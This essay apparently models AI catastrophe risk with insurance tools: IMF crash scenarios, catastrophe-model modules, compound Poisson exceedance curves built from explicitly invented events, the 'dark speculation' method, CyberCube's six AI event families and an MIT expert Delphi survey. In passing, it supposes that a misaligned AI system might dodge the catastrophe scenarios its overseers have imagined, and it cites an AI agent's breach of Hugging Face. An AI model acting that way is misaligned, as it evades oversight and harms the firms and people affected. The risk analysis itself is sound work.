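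The IMF included a collapse of the AI boom among the scenarios in its October 2026 outlook, but press accounts differ on the size of the damage. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*, writes that by 2028 the collapse would reduce global output by up to 0.4 percentage points, investment by up to 1.3 and consumption by up to 0.6. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) reports that global output in 2028 would be 1.1% below forecast and American output 1.8% below. According to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower.

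These accounts may describe different scenarios or different measures. A fall in growth differs from a fall in the level of output, since growth that is one percentage point lower for two years leaves output about 2% lower. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts the effect of its scenarios on the level of output. With world output rounded to $120tn a year, reductions of 0.4% to 1.3% come to about $0.5tn to $1.6tn in a single year. The lower figure is about as large as Verisk's 1-in-100-year insured loss from natural catastrophes, although Verisk's figure measures insurance claims rather than output.

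None of these figures is a point on an exceedance curve. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was, according to 凤凰网. Srivastava would call it a stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, which can be stated without a probability. Surveys of worried investors can't supply that probability either. In the Federal Reserve's spring 2026 survey, 50% of respondents named AI as a notable risk to financial stability, up from 30% six months earlier. But the survey had only about 20 respondents, as Insurance Business notes, and the share who name a risk is not the probability that it will happen.

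The baseline is questionable too. The IMF compares a crash with a forecast in which the boom continues. Georgieva writes that the boom is already lifting growth, especially in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply hardware. If investors are building more data centres than anyone will need, some of that growth could not have lasted, and comparing a crash with the forecast overstates the loss. Comparing it with an economy that never had the boom would give a smaller loss, or possibly a gain. For an annual curve I would use the forecast, because businesses and governments plan around it, but I would also show the result for a baseline with slower AI investment.

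### Transfers and real losses

When AI shares lose $1tn in value, their owners are $1tn poorer on paper, but the data centres and workers' skills are still there. Most of the $1tn is a transfer between investors, because those who sold before the fall kept money that later buyers lost, and those who buy afterwards pay less for the same future profits.

The real losses from a market correction come from how people respond to it. 葛 reported that at an IMF press conference in October, the IMF's Athanasios Vamvakidis said a correction might at first stay within technology shares. It would then reach the wider economy as investment fell and shareholders who felt poorer spent less, which could bring down other prices. Vamvakidis added that governments now have little room to limit the damage.

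An invented crash shows the difference:

| Consequence | Amount | Real loss to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall in value | $1,000bn | $0 |
| Bankrupt firms leave debts unpaid | $20bn | $0 |
| Lawyers and administrators wind up the bankrupt firms | $3bn | $3bn |
| Businesses produce less over the next two years | $150bn | $150bn |
| Total | $1,173bn | $153bn |

Adding everything up gives a figure almost eight times the real loss. The unpaid debts are a transfer because the lenders lose what the borrowers have already received. Winding up the firms takes time that people could have spent on something else, and the lost output is never recovered.

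A fall in share prices sometimes reflects a real loss. Suppose an AI incident leads governments to ban a useful product, and the company's shares fall because it will earn less. The fall is an early estimate of the profits lost to the ban, so an analyst can count the fall or the lost profits, but not both. If shares fall because investors realise that a product never worked, no profits are lost, because the product was never going to earn them.

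The same accounting applies to investment in AI firms. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 deals in which investors provided AI firms with about $300bn in equity and $650bn in debt, in exchange for $1.4tn in promised future revenue. The three amounts add up to $2.35tn, but this total measures exposure rather than possible loss, because the AI firms may use the invested money to pay for the services they have promised to buy, so the same dollars can be counted more than once.

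Circular AI deals make a severe loss more likely. If an AI firm gets into trouble, its backers lose the revenue it promised them just as their investment in it falls in value. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Borrowing adds to the risk. The big data-centre companies now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, and lenders can force investors who bought shares with borrowed money to sell when prices fall.

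Some of this happened on a small scale in November 2026. Technology shares fell sharply after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, because investors expected stricter AI regulation and slower data centre construction. Some investors had to provide more collateral for their loans, posttoday reported. Two weeks later, Georgieva saw no "major correction" so far but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

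If AI share prices fell because of an election, the fall would not belong in a curve meant to measure the benefits of safer models, because an election is not an AI failure. A pension fund holding AI shares would still want to include the whole fall in its own curve, since all of it is a loss to the fund. Recording the trigger of each repricing event lets analysts build both curves.

### Deaths, rights and political harms

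Money is a poor unit for many of the harms people fear from AI. R-BED sorts consequences into 12 categories: physical safety, security, privacy, finance, law and regulation, discrimination, psychological harm, dignity and autonomy, continuity of operations, the environment, society and institutions, and reputation and trust. A single event can fall into several categories, as when a leak of medical records harms privacy and may also lead to a fine and a loss of customers. Srivastava would describe the event under each category but record any sum of money only once, and would not put a price on the other harms.

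Measuring each kind of loss in its own unit produces a separate curve for each unit. One curve might give the probability that AI incidents kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people in a year, and another might give the probability that they cost at least $1bn. For rights violations, the unit could be the number of people wrongly arrested or the total days they spend in detention.

Many political harms have no natural unit. An analyst can still define levels of increasing severity, such as a disputed local election, a national election that has to be held again, and a government that stays in power after losing. Ranking the levels is enough to estimate the probability of reaching or passing each one. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse one level is than another, and nobody can say how many disputed local elections equal one government that stays in power after losing. Average annual loss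 and tail value at risk can't be calculated without that information, so neither is available for these harms.

Separate curves hide which harms occur together. If one curve shows a 1% chance of 100 deaths and another a 1% chance of a $10bn loss, a reader can't tell whether these are one disaster or two. The chance of at least one of them is 1% if they are the same event and 2% if they never coincide. Separate curves also leave decision-makers to weigh deaths against dollars themselves, and they may never explain how they did so.

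Converting all losses to money produces a single curve and ranking, but both depend on the value assigned to a life. Suppose an accident kills 200 people and does $0.5bn of damage, while a cyberattack kills five and does $3bn. At $5m per death, the accident costs $1.5bn and the cyberattack about $3bn. At $20m per death, the accident costs $4.5bn and the cyberattack $3.1bn. The ranking reverses at about $12.8m per death, but a reader who sees only the final curve can't tell that it depends on this value.

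The thresholds in current laws and policies contain rough prices of this kind. California's law lists 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside $1bn in damage, which works out to $20m per person. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists thousands of deaths or injuries alongside hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is closer to $100m per person. These are not official values, because neither document describes the two kinds of loss as equally bad and both count injuries as well as deaths. A severity scale, such as experts may use in a Delphi survey, has the same problem if each level covers both deaths and dollars.

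Converting deaths into money fails for the worst outcomes. At $10m per death, the death of 8 billion people would cost $80,000tn, more than 600 times a year's world output. Prices for a life usually come from what people will pay to avoid small risks, so they are little help in valuing human extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would add $80bn to the average annual loss, so the average would depend mostly on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

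Converting harms to money also implies that enough money can make up for any harm. Srivastava rejects this for what R-BED calls categorical prohibitions, which no business benefit can offset. A government might treat torture or election rigging the same way. Violations should then be counted separately, with a limit that does not depend on how much money the system saves.

For most purposes, I think it is best to record deaths, dollars and other measurable harms separately for each event, and to convert them to a common unit only at the end, at a stated price. Anyone who disagrees with the price can then change it and recalculate the curve, and the record still shows which deaths and dollar losses came from the same event.

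## Building an event set and a first exceedance curve

Loss records cover only past events, and AI has caused few large losses. Hurricane modellers have a similar problem, because severe storms rarely hit any one place. They build an event set, which is a long list of simulated events, each with an annual rate and a loss, and calculate the exceedance curve from it. An analyst can build an event set for AI too, although much less of it would be based on data.

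### The modules of a catastrophe model

Catastrophe models produce the losses in an event set in stages. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, lists hazard, vulnerability and financial terms as the three modules. Clark and colleagues add that the key input is the exposure data, an inventory of the property at risk.

The hazard module describes what happens and how often. For a hurricane, it contains the landfall point, peak wind speed, size and annual rate, and uses formulas to estimate the wind at each address. For an outage at an AI provider, it would contain the services and regions affected, the duration, and whether the model stopped working or gave wrong answers. It would estimate the effect on each firm from the firm's dependence on the provider instead of its distance, since a firm thousands of miles away may have to stop work at once even if the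 data centre's neighbours are unaffected.

According to Gao, modellers usually expand a few hundred historical disasters into tens of thousands of simulated ones by copying them and varying their features. An analyst could do this with the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by changing its length, the notice given and the number of users. That would produce thousands of simulated withdrawals but no market crashes. Gao also criticises building a separate model for each region and type of disaster, because this handles linked losses badly. An AI event set with separate lists of outages, attacks and market falls would have the same weakness.

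Exposure data for buildings include the address, replacement value and type of construction. The equivalent data for AI would show which firms use which models, for what work, how much that work is worth and whether another model could do it. Little of this is visible from outside. In *Machine State of Mind*, a report by the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum write that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. They expect even well-meant answers to questionnaires to be wrong or incomplete, and conclude that insurers will need to observe companies frequently from the inside, with their consent. Martin Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, notes that a newly launched cyber insurance programme in Asia is marketed as needing no internal access.

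One workaround is to invent the details while keeping the totals realistic. The US Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes an artificial portfolio of about 2 million cyber policies, which the office built from anonymised data on about 60 insurers and sample policies from a modelling firm's database. Someone modelling AI risk could likewise take the real number of firms in each industry and assume how many depend on each provider. The result could still be badly wrong if dependence is more concentrated than assumed. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a report in which the reinsurance broker warns that flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that existing methods have difficulty modelling this accumulation.

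The vulnerability module converts the hazard into damage. For each wind speed and type of building, a damage function gives the average repair cost as a share of the replacement value. An AI version could give the share of daily output that a firm loses in outages of different lengths. A call centre might lose most of its output within hours, while a research team could catch up the following week. There are few insurance claims for estimating the AI functions, but hurricane modellers partly have the same problem. Clark and colleagues write that most hurricane damage functions rest on expert judgement, even though insurers have shared claims data for states such as Florida.

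The financial module applies deductibles, limits, exclusions and reinsurance. Analysts need it only for a curve of insured losses and can skip it when measuring society's losses. Clark and colleagues describe this module as essentially the same for all types of disaster, but for AI it may be the least settled module, because insurers have not agreed which policies cover which losses. Laux and colleagues provide a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, with all 66 cells left blank for each insurer to mark as covered, unclear or excluded.

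An invented outage shows how the stages fit together:

| Stage | Invented outage at an AI provider | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The service is down for two days | |
| Exposure | 10,000 firms have work that depends on it, worth $200,000 a day each | $4bn of work exposed |
| Vulnerability | Each firm loses 25% of that work and catches up on the rest | $1bn lost |
| Financial terms | 4,000 firms have insurance that excludes the first 12 hours and pays at most $50,000 | $200m insured |

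The insured figure assumes that every firm loses $100,000. Excluding the first 12 hours reduces each insured firm's loss to $75,000, of which the policy pays $50,000. If half the firms instead lost $200,000 and the other half lost nothing, the total loss would still be $1bn. But if the insured firms were split in the same way, insurers would pay only $100m, because the $50,000 cap would still apply. Modellers call this variation between firms or buildings secondary uncertainty. A model that uses only average damage can get insured losses badly wrong.

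### The compound Poisson model

The standard way to turn rates and losses into a yearly total is the compound Poisson model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, also start from it in their work on catastrophic AI risk. The year's total loss is

L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of harmful events in the year and each Z is the loss from one event. If N is zero, so is L. Both N and the losses are random. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, so with an average of λ events a year, the probability of exactly n is

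P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

The model assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year. Each loss Z comes from the same severity distribution and does not depend on the other losses or on the number of events. The average annual loss is then λ × E[Z], and its variance is λ × E[Z²]. Because the variance depends on squared losses, a rare huge loss can account for almost all of it.

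If the event set contains several kinds of event, their rates add up. Let Λ(x) be the combined rate of all events that cost at least x. The probability that none of them happens in a year is e^(−Λ(x)), so the probability of at least one is

1 − e^(−Λ(x)).

Calculating this for every x gives the occurrence curve, which counts only the largest loss in a year. The aggregate curve, which counts the year's total loss, can't be lower, because the total is at least as large as any single loss in it.

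The aggregate curve usually has no simple formula, so modellers simulate it. For each simulated year, a computer randomly draws the number of events and a loss for each, then adds up the losses. After many thousands of simulated years, the share with total losses of at least x is the estimated probability that a year's losses will reach x.

### A curve from five invented events

All the rates and losses in this event set are invented to show the arithmetic, and none of them is a forecast.

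| Invented event | Annual rate | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of an AI provider | 0.5 | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| Forced withdrawal of a leading model | 0.2 | $5bn | $1bn |
| Cyberattack on many firms | 0.05 | $50bn | $2.5bn |
| Infrastructure or market disruption | 0.01 | $500bn | $5bn |
| Civilisation-scale loss | 0.001 | $50tn | $50bn |
| All events | 0.761 | | $59bn |

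A rate of 0.5 means one provider failure every two years on average. The chance of at least one in a given year is only 39%, because some years have two or more. The $5bn withdrawal costs far more than the $59m example in the previous section because firms have relied on the withdrawn model for much longer and can't easily replace it.

To build the curve, the analyst adds up the rates from the largest loss to the smallest and converts each total into a probability:

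| Loss reaches or passes | Cumulative annual rate | Probability in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50tn | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| $500bn | 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 | 1.1% | 91 years |
| $50bn | 0.011 + 0.05 = 0.061 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| $5bn | 0.061 + 0.2 = 0.261 | 23% | 4.4 years |
| $1bn | 0.261 + 0.5 = 0.761 | 53% | 1.9 years |

These probabilities are from the occurrence curve. The aggregate curve differs from it by less than 0.02 percentage points at the five losses in the table, but by more at losses between them. For example, two provider failures in the same year together cost $2bn, although neither reaches that amount alone, so the chance of a loss of at least $2bn is 23% on the occurrence curve and 30% on the aggregate curve. The chances are 5.9% and 7.6% at $10bn, and 1.1% and 1.2% at $100bn.

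A more realistic event set would give each kind of event its own range of losses, which would smooth the steps in the curve. It would also allow for links between events, since a cyberattack could lead a government to withdraw a model.

If only a civilisation-scale loss counts as a catastrophe, an endpoint reading reduces the example to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a 99.9% chance of none. The 99.9% includes both years with no harmful event (about 46.7% of all years) and years with at least one that costs between $1bn and $500bn (53.2%).

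The endpoint reading does better on average annual loss. With a dollar figure attached, the one event it keeps accounts for $50bn of the $59bn, or 85%. Whether the other $9bn a year matters depends on who is using the result. But the $59bn average depends mostly on the rate of the civilisation-scale loss, the rate for which an analyst would have the least evidence:

| Annual rate of civilisation-scale loss | Average annual loss | Chance of losing at least $500bn | Chance of losing at least $1bn |
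|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $14bn | 1.0% | 53% |
| 0.001 | $59bn | 1.1% | 53% |
| 0.01 | $509bn | 2.0% | 54% |

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. World output is about $120tn a year, so a $50tn loss is about five months of output, which seems low for the collapse of civilisation. Valuing the collapse as human extinction, at $10m per death, would raise the average annual loss from $59bn to about $80tn, but the chance of losing at least $50tn would still be 0.1%. The value placed on the worst outcome therefore affects the average much more than it affects the probabilities on the curve.

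Simulation also adds some error. In 10,000 simulated years, this event set would produce about ten civilisation-scale losses on average, with a standard deviation of about three. A difference of three losses would move the estimated average annual loss by about $16bn.

The Federal Insurance Office used 10,000 simulations to model real insurers' exposure to cyberattacks. For a fast-spreading ransomware attack, the average annual loss across 61 insurers was $238.9m. The 1-in-20-year and 1-in-50-year losses were zero, but the 1-in-100-year loss was $3.29bn and the 1-in-1,000-year loss was $49.21bn. If each simulation represents a year, the last figure depends on only about ten simulated years. These results are for ordinary cyberattacks, but they show that modellers can already calculate exceedance curves for disasters that spread through software.

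### When events have no precedent

The simplest estimate of an annual rate is the number of events, N, divided by the number of years observed, T. Its standard error is √N/T. Laux and colleagues describe the withdrawal of Fable 5 as the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. One such event in the roughly four years since the release of ChatGPT gives a rate of 0.25 a year, with a standard error of 0.25. The invented rate of 0.2 fits this record, but so do 0.05 and 0.7.

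For an event that has never happened, the method gives a rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Four years without an event rule out very little. Even if a type of event happened three times every four years on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years.

Terrorism insurers have long had to estimate losses from events with no precedent. According to Clark and colleagues, rates in terrorism models depend heavily on the judgement of counterterrorism experts, who know that past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. Damage from conventional attacks is easier to estimate because engineers understand it well.

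The US government asks insurers to estimate such losses every year. Its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program pays part of insurers' losses from major attacks and collects data from them in return. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) directs participating insurers to respond and, as in earlier years, includes a new hypothetical attack. The Treasury specifies the attack's location, the number of deaths and injuries, and the extent of the damage. Each insurer then works out what it would owe under its current policies, and how much of that its reinsurers and the government would pay. Small insurers do not have to answer these questions.

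The 2025 scenario was a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey, and the insurers' estimates add up to about $1.5bn. The 2026 scenario involved data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and produced estimates of about $14.6bn, including about $12.9bn in cyber losses. Insurers can make such estimates without records of a similar event because they know whom they insure and on what terms.

The exercise leaves out two things that an AI version would need. It estimates the cost of an attack but not its likelihood, so it gives a loss for the event set without a rate. It also usually leaves out liability claims, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. Such claims made up 12% of losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks, according to one estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office. The share could be higher after an AI failure, when customers, software firms and the model's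 developer might all blame one another.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent version of this exercise for AI that would also estimate probabilities. They call it dark speculation. It divides possible catastrophes into three groups:

- Observed events have already happened.
- Imagined events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for others to estimate their rate and cost.
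- Unimagined events have neither happened nor occurred to anyone.

Events can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but never back. We would eventually observe every possible event just by waiting, but probably not within any useful time. We speculate in order to imagine events sooner.

The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
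2. A separate community of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any catastrophes that happen in the meantime.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. The agency publishes the narrative and the new estimates.
6. The agency writes another narrative, and the process repeats.

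Each narrative has to state who does what, in what order and in what circumstances. The most useful ones also include a turning point where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the loss. For a forced withdrawal, this could be the day a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards and decides whether to tell the government. Underwriters can then judge how likely each step is, and policymakers can see where to intervene. Carpenter and colleagues contrast such narratives with prediction markets, where traders usually bet on much vaguer questions.

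A narrative about one provider failing on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. In an event set, it therefore has to represent a category, as "pipe break" does in Kaplan and Garrick's work, and the underwriters need to estimate the rate of the whole category. The categories must not overlap. If two narratives describe similar cyberattacks and the underwriters give each the full rate of 0.05, the event set will contain twice as many attacks as they intended.

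#### Comparison with history alone

The result of step 4 is what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate. It equals

Σ λ̂ₖ ξ̂ₖ over observed events + Σ λ̂ₖ ξ̂ₖ over imagined events,

where λ̂ₖ is the estimated rate of event k and ξ̂ₖ is its estimated average loss. Unimagined events are missing because nobody can estimate them. The result is an average annual loss, so an analyst who wants an exceedance curve has to ask the underwriters for a range of losses for each event as well as the average.

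The paper compares this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history but still picks up some imagined risks by chance. If the analyst captures a share πₖ of each imagined risk, the estimate differs from the speculative one by

Σ (πₖ − 1) λ̂ₖ ξ̂ₖ over imagined events.

The difference is negative whenever the analyst misses anything. Suppose that, in the invented event set, provider failures and withdrawals are observed events and the other three are imagined. The imagined events contribute $57.5bn to the average annual loss. An analyst who captures 20% of that loss would estimate a total of $13bn instead of $59bn, and would also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. Carpenter and colleagues add that the advantage of speculation is greatest at the start and shrinks if other analysts learn about the imagined risks in other ways.

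This comparison is weaker than it looks because it treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard of accuracy. An analyst who leaves out any of the underwriters' events will get a lower average loss, whether or not those events are realistic. Suppose the underwriters put the rate of a civilisation-scale loss at 0.001 but the true rate is 0.00001. The true average annual loss is then $9.5bn. The speculative estimate of $59bn is $49.5bn too high, while an analyst who counts only observed events gets $1.5bn, which is $8bn too low. In this case, counting only observed events gives the better estimate of the average, even though it misses three kinds of event.

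The paper allows for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. Such errors make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it. For catastrophes that nobody has seen, it seems at least as likely that the underwriters would all err in the same direction.

#### Keeping narrators and underwriters apart

Speculation may exaggerate risks, and Carpenter and colleagues guard against this mainly by having one group write the narratives and another estimate the probabilities. A narrator's job is to come up with disasters, and someone who has spent weeks on a vivid one may come to think it likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily give it a rate close to zero.

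The separation works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If a narrator makes the loss ten times larger, the underwriters have to cut the rate to a tenth just to keep the expected loss the same. The paper assumes they have this skill without explaining where it comes from. When underwriters estimate losses from a terrorist attack, they can check the policies they have sold, but they have no comparable records for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Separation also helps little if both groups read the same news and share the same fears. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could produce an estimate high enough to make a regulator ban or delay a technology without good reason.

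#### Assumptions

The model assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate and that one catastrophe does not make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They argue that speculation would still be useful and that a more complex model could include these links.

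The formula for the combined estimate also requires a finite average loss, and the average is infinite if severity has a tail index of 1 or less. The occurrence curve would still exist in that case, which is another reason to ask the underwriters for more than an average.

Speculation covers only sudden losses and deliberately excludes slow changes in risk. Its estimate would therefore omit a gradual loss of human skills, however large the eventual cost.

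Narrators may also keep writing about dramatic or familiar disasters, and analysts who have imagined a hundred catastrophes may become too confident that they have thought of everything. A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might avoid the actions its overseers have described and choose one they have not. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some narratives secret, although this conflicts with publishing them in step 5 and would make outside criticism harder.

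### CyberCube's six event families

Narrators are less likely to overlook whole areas of risk if they start from a list of possible causes. CyberCube (2026) published one on September 1, 2026, to help insurers and their clients anticipate where AI losses will fall. It sorts AI events into six families:

| Family | What goes wrong | An example from CyberCube |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | An AI system's design or training violates legal rights | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors over pirated books |
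| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from an AI system | Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report costing about A$440,000 that contained invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI system makes a harmful decision itself | The breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent |
| AI physical perils | An AI system's decision injures people or damages property | A $243m award against Tesla after a fatal crash |
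| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate AI systems | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6m |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or supplier fails, is compromised or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

The invented event set is ordered by size, but its events can also be grouped by cause using CyberCube's families. Provider failures and forced withdrawals both belong to the supply chain and dependency failure family, which Laux and colleagues consider among the most systemic because one event can affect every user of a model. The invented cyberattack belongs to adversarial exploitation. Damage to infrastructure could count as a physical peril.

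The comparison also shows that the invented set omits copyright claims, although the settlement with authors was larger than the set's $1bn provider failure. The set also omits bad advice and wrong decisions. Most of these cost far less than $1bn each, but they could happen often enough for their total to matter, and only the aggregate curve would show that.

None of the six families in CyberCube's list covers repricing losses from a fall in AI share prices. The report discusses capital markets only as a constraint on the AI supply chain, which makes sense for a company whose customers mainly insure property and liability. The list also has no family for civilisation-scale loss, although its physical perils include the use of AI to design biological agents.

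Some events could fit more than one family. Hallucinations, bias and leaks of confidential data appear under both output failure and decision failure, depending on whether a person or the AI system takes the final action. Putting confidential data into a public AI model is an output failure if an employee does it by accident and adversarial exploitation if they do it deliberately. A single attack could also compromise a model, spread to its users and shut down a power station, which would involve three families. To avoid counting it three times, an analyst can assign the event to the family of its first cause and record all its losses there.

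CyberCube's report gives no rates or loss distributions for its families, despite its subtitle, *A Framework for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk*. Its examples, which include both a single airline passenger's refund and a $1.5bn settlement, can't be used to estimate them. CyberCube chose the examples to illustrate the families, so their frequencies and sizes may be nothing like those of AI losses in general. The families are more useful for planning speculative narratives. An agency could commission several for each family, including undramatic ones such as a billing error repeated across thousands of firms, and add a seventh category for market losses.

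## Getting severity distributions from experts

CyberCube's six families come without rates or losses, and there are almost no records of severe AI events to estimate these from, so an analyst has to ask experts. To give a loss severity distribution, an expert has to assign probabilities across losses of many sizes instead of estimating a single probability of catastrophe.

Researchers have tried to get severity distributions from experts in two ways. Some show experts a list of harm levels and ask how likely each one is. Others break the path to a loss into steps, ask experts about each step, and calculate the distribution from the answers.

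### A hundred points over five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took the first approach. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

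For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, defined the levels for ten types of harm and told experts to use the highest level that any type would reach. Three of the ten types give an idea of the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
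|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100bn to $10tn or more | Global democratic collapse |

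The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make cost-effective efforts, which Saeri and colleagues deliberately left vague, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity, where negligible counts as 1 and catastrophic as 5:

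| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

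Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it started high. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce, believed work on them had already begun, or had more room to lower their estimates.

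The team collected whole distributions but mainly publicised the top severity level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, lists the 18 risks first among its findings, so someone who reads only the headline sees 18 endpoint scenarios. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, also opens on the catastrophic level and describes each figure as the percentage of experts who chose that level. The 21.5% figure is actually the average number of points that experts gave to catastrophic harm.

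### An exceedance table for one risk

Adding up the points from the worst level down gives an exceedance curve. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives a made-up example in which an expert puts 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. The chance of at least severe harm is then 20%, the chance of at least substantial harm is 50%, and the chance of at least minor harm is 80%.

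The average severity in this example is 2.55, which equals 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05. The average always equals one plus the chances of reaching each higher level, because every outcome starts with one point and gains another for each further level it reaches. So the average severity and the chance of catastrophe together limit what the rest of the curve can look like.

For dangerous capabilities, the average is 3.49 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.215. The other three probabilities must therefore add up to 3.49 − 1 − 0.215 = 2.275. None of them can exceed 100%, and the chance of reaching a level can't rise as the level gets worse. That leaves these ranges:

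| Harm is at least | Financial loss at that level | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10,000 | 76% to 100% |
| Substantial | $1m | 64% to 100% |
| Severe | $100m | 28% to 76% |
| Catastrophic | $100bn | 21.5% |

The ranges, which the study's open data can narrow, already show that the panel put at least 42% of the probability on the two middle levels, substantial and severe. An endpoint scenario would give only a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and a 78.5% chance of none, but more than half of that 78.5% covers outcomes with casualties, losses of at least $1m or comparable damage of another kind. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the experts were less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would occur.

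The three lower probabilities for false information add up to 2.312, slightly more than the same sum for dangerous capabilities. The panel must therefore have thought false information more likely to reach at least one of the lower levels, although it gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe. The two curves cross, like those that Kaplan and Garrick drew. But the difference is small, and the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped, so another panel might not reproduce it.

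Most of the benefit of mitigations also comes at severity levels below the top one. With mitigations, average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. For dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points, which accounts for only 0.10 points of the fall in that risk's average severity. At least 70% of the fall came from lower chances of reaching the other levels.

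If the chance of catastrophe were the same each year and the years were independent, a 21.5% chance over five years would be about 4.7% a year, or a return period of 21 years. For someone who expects AI to become more dangerous by 2030, the chance would be below 4.7% in the first year and above it in the last.

### The missing range between $10bn and $100bn

The average severity score treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, although the two steps differ greatly in money. If we value each level at its lowest possible loss for MIT FutureTech's made-up expert, catastrophic harm contributes $5bn to the expected loss. The other four levels together contribute about $15m, even though the middle levels hold 45% of the probability.

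This is a good argument for endpoint scenarios, at least for someone who cares only about expected loss. It seems to hold for dangerous capabilities too. If every rating had been about money, catastrophic harm would add at least 21.5% of $100bn, or $21.5bn, to the expected loss over five years. Severe harm has a probability of at most 54% and a loss of at most $10bn, so it would add at most $5.4bn.

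The scale has no level for losses between $10bn and $100bn, and one panellist asked which category to use for them. If experts put such losses in the severe category, that category could add up to $54bn, and the middle of the distribution could matter more than the top. If they put them in the catastrophic category, the chance of losing $100bn is lower than 21.5%.

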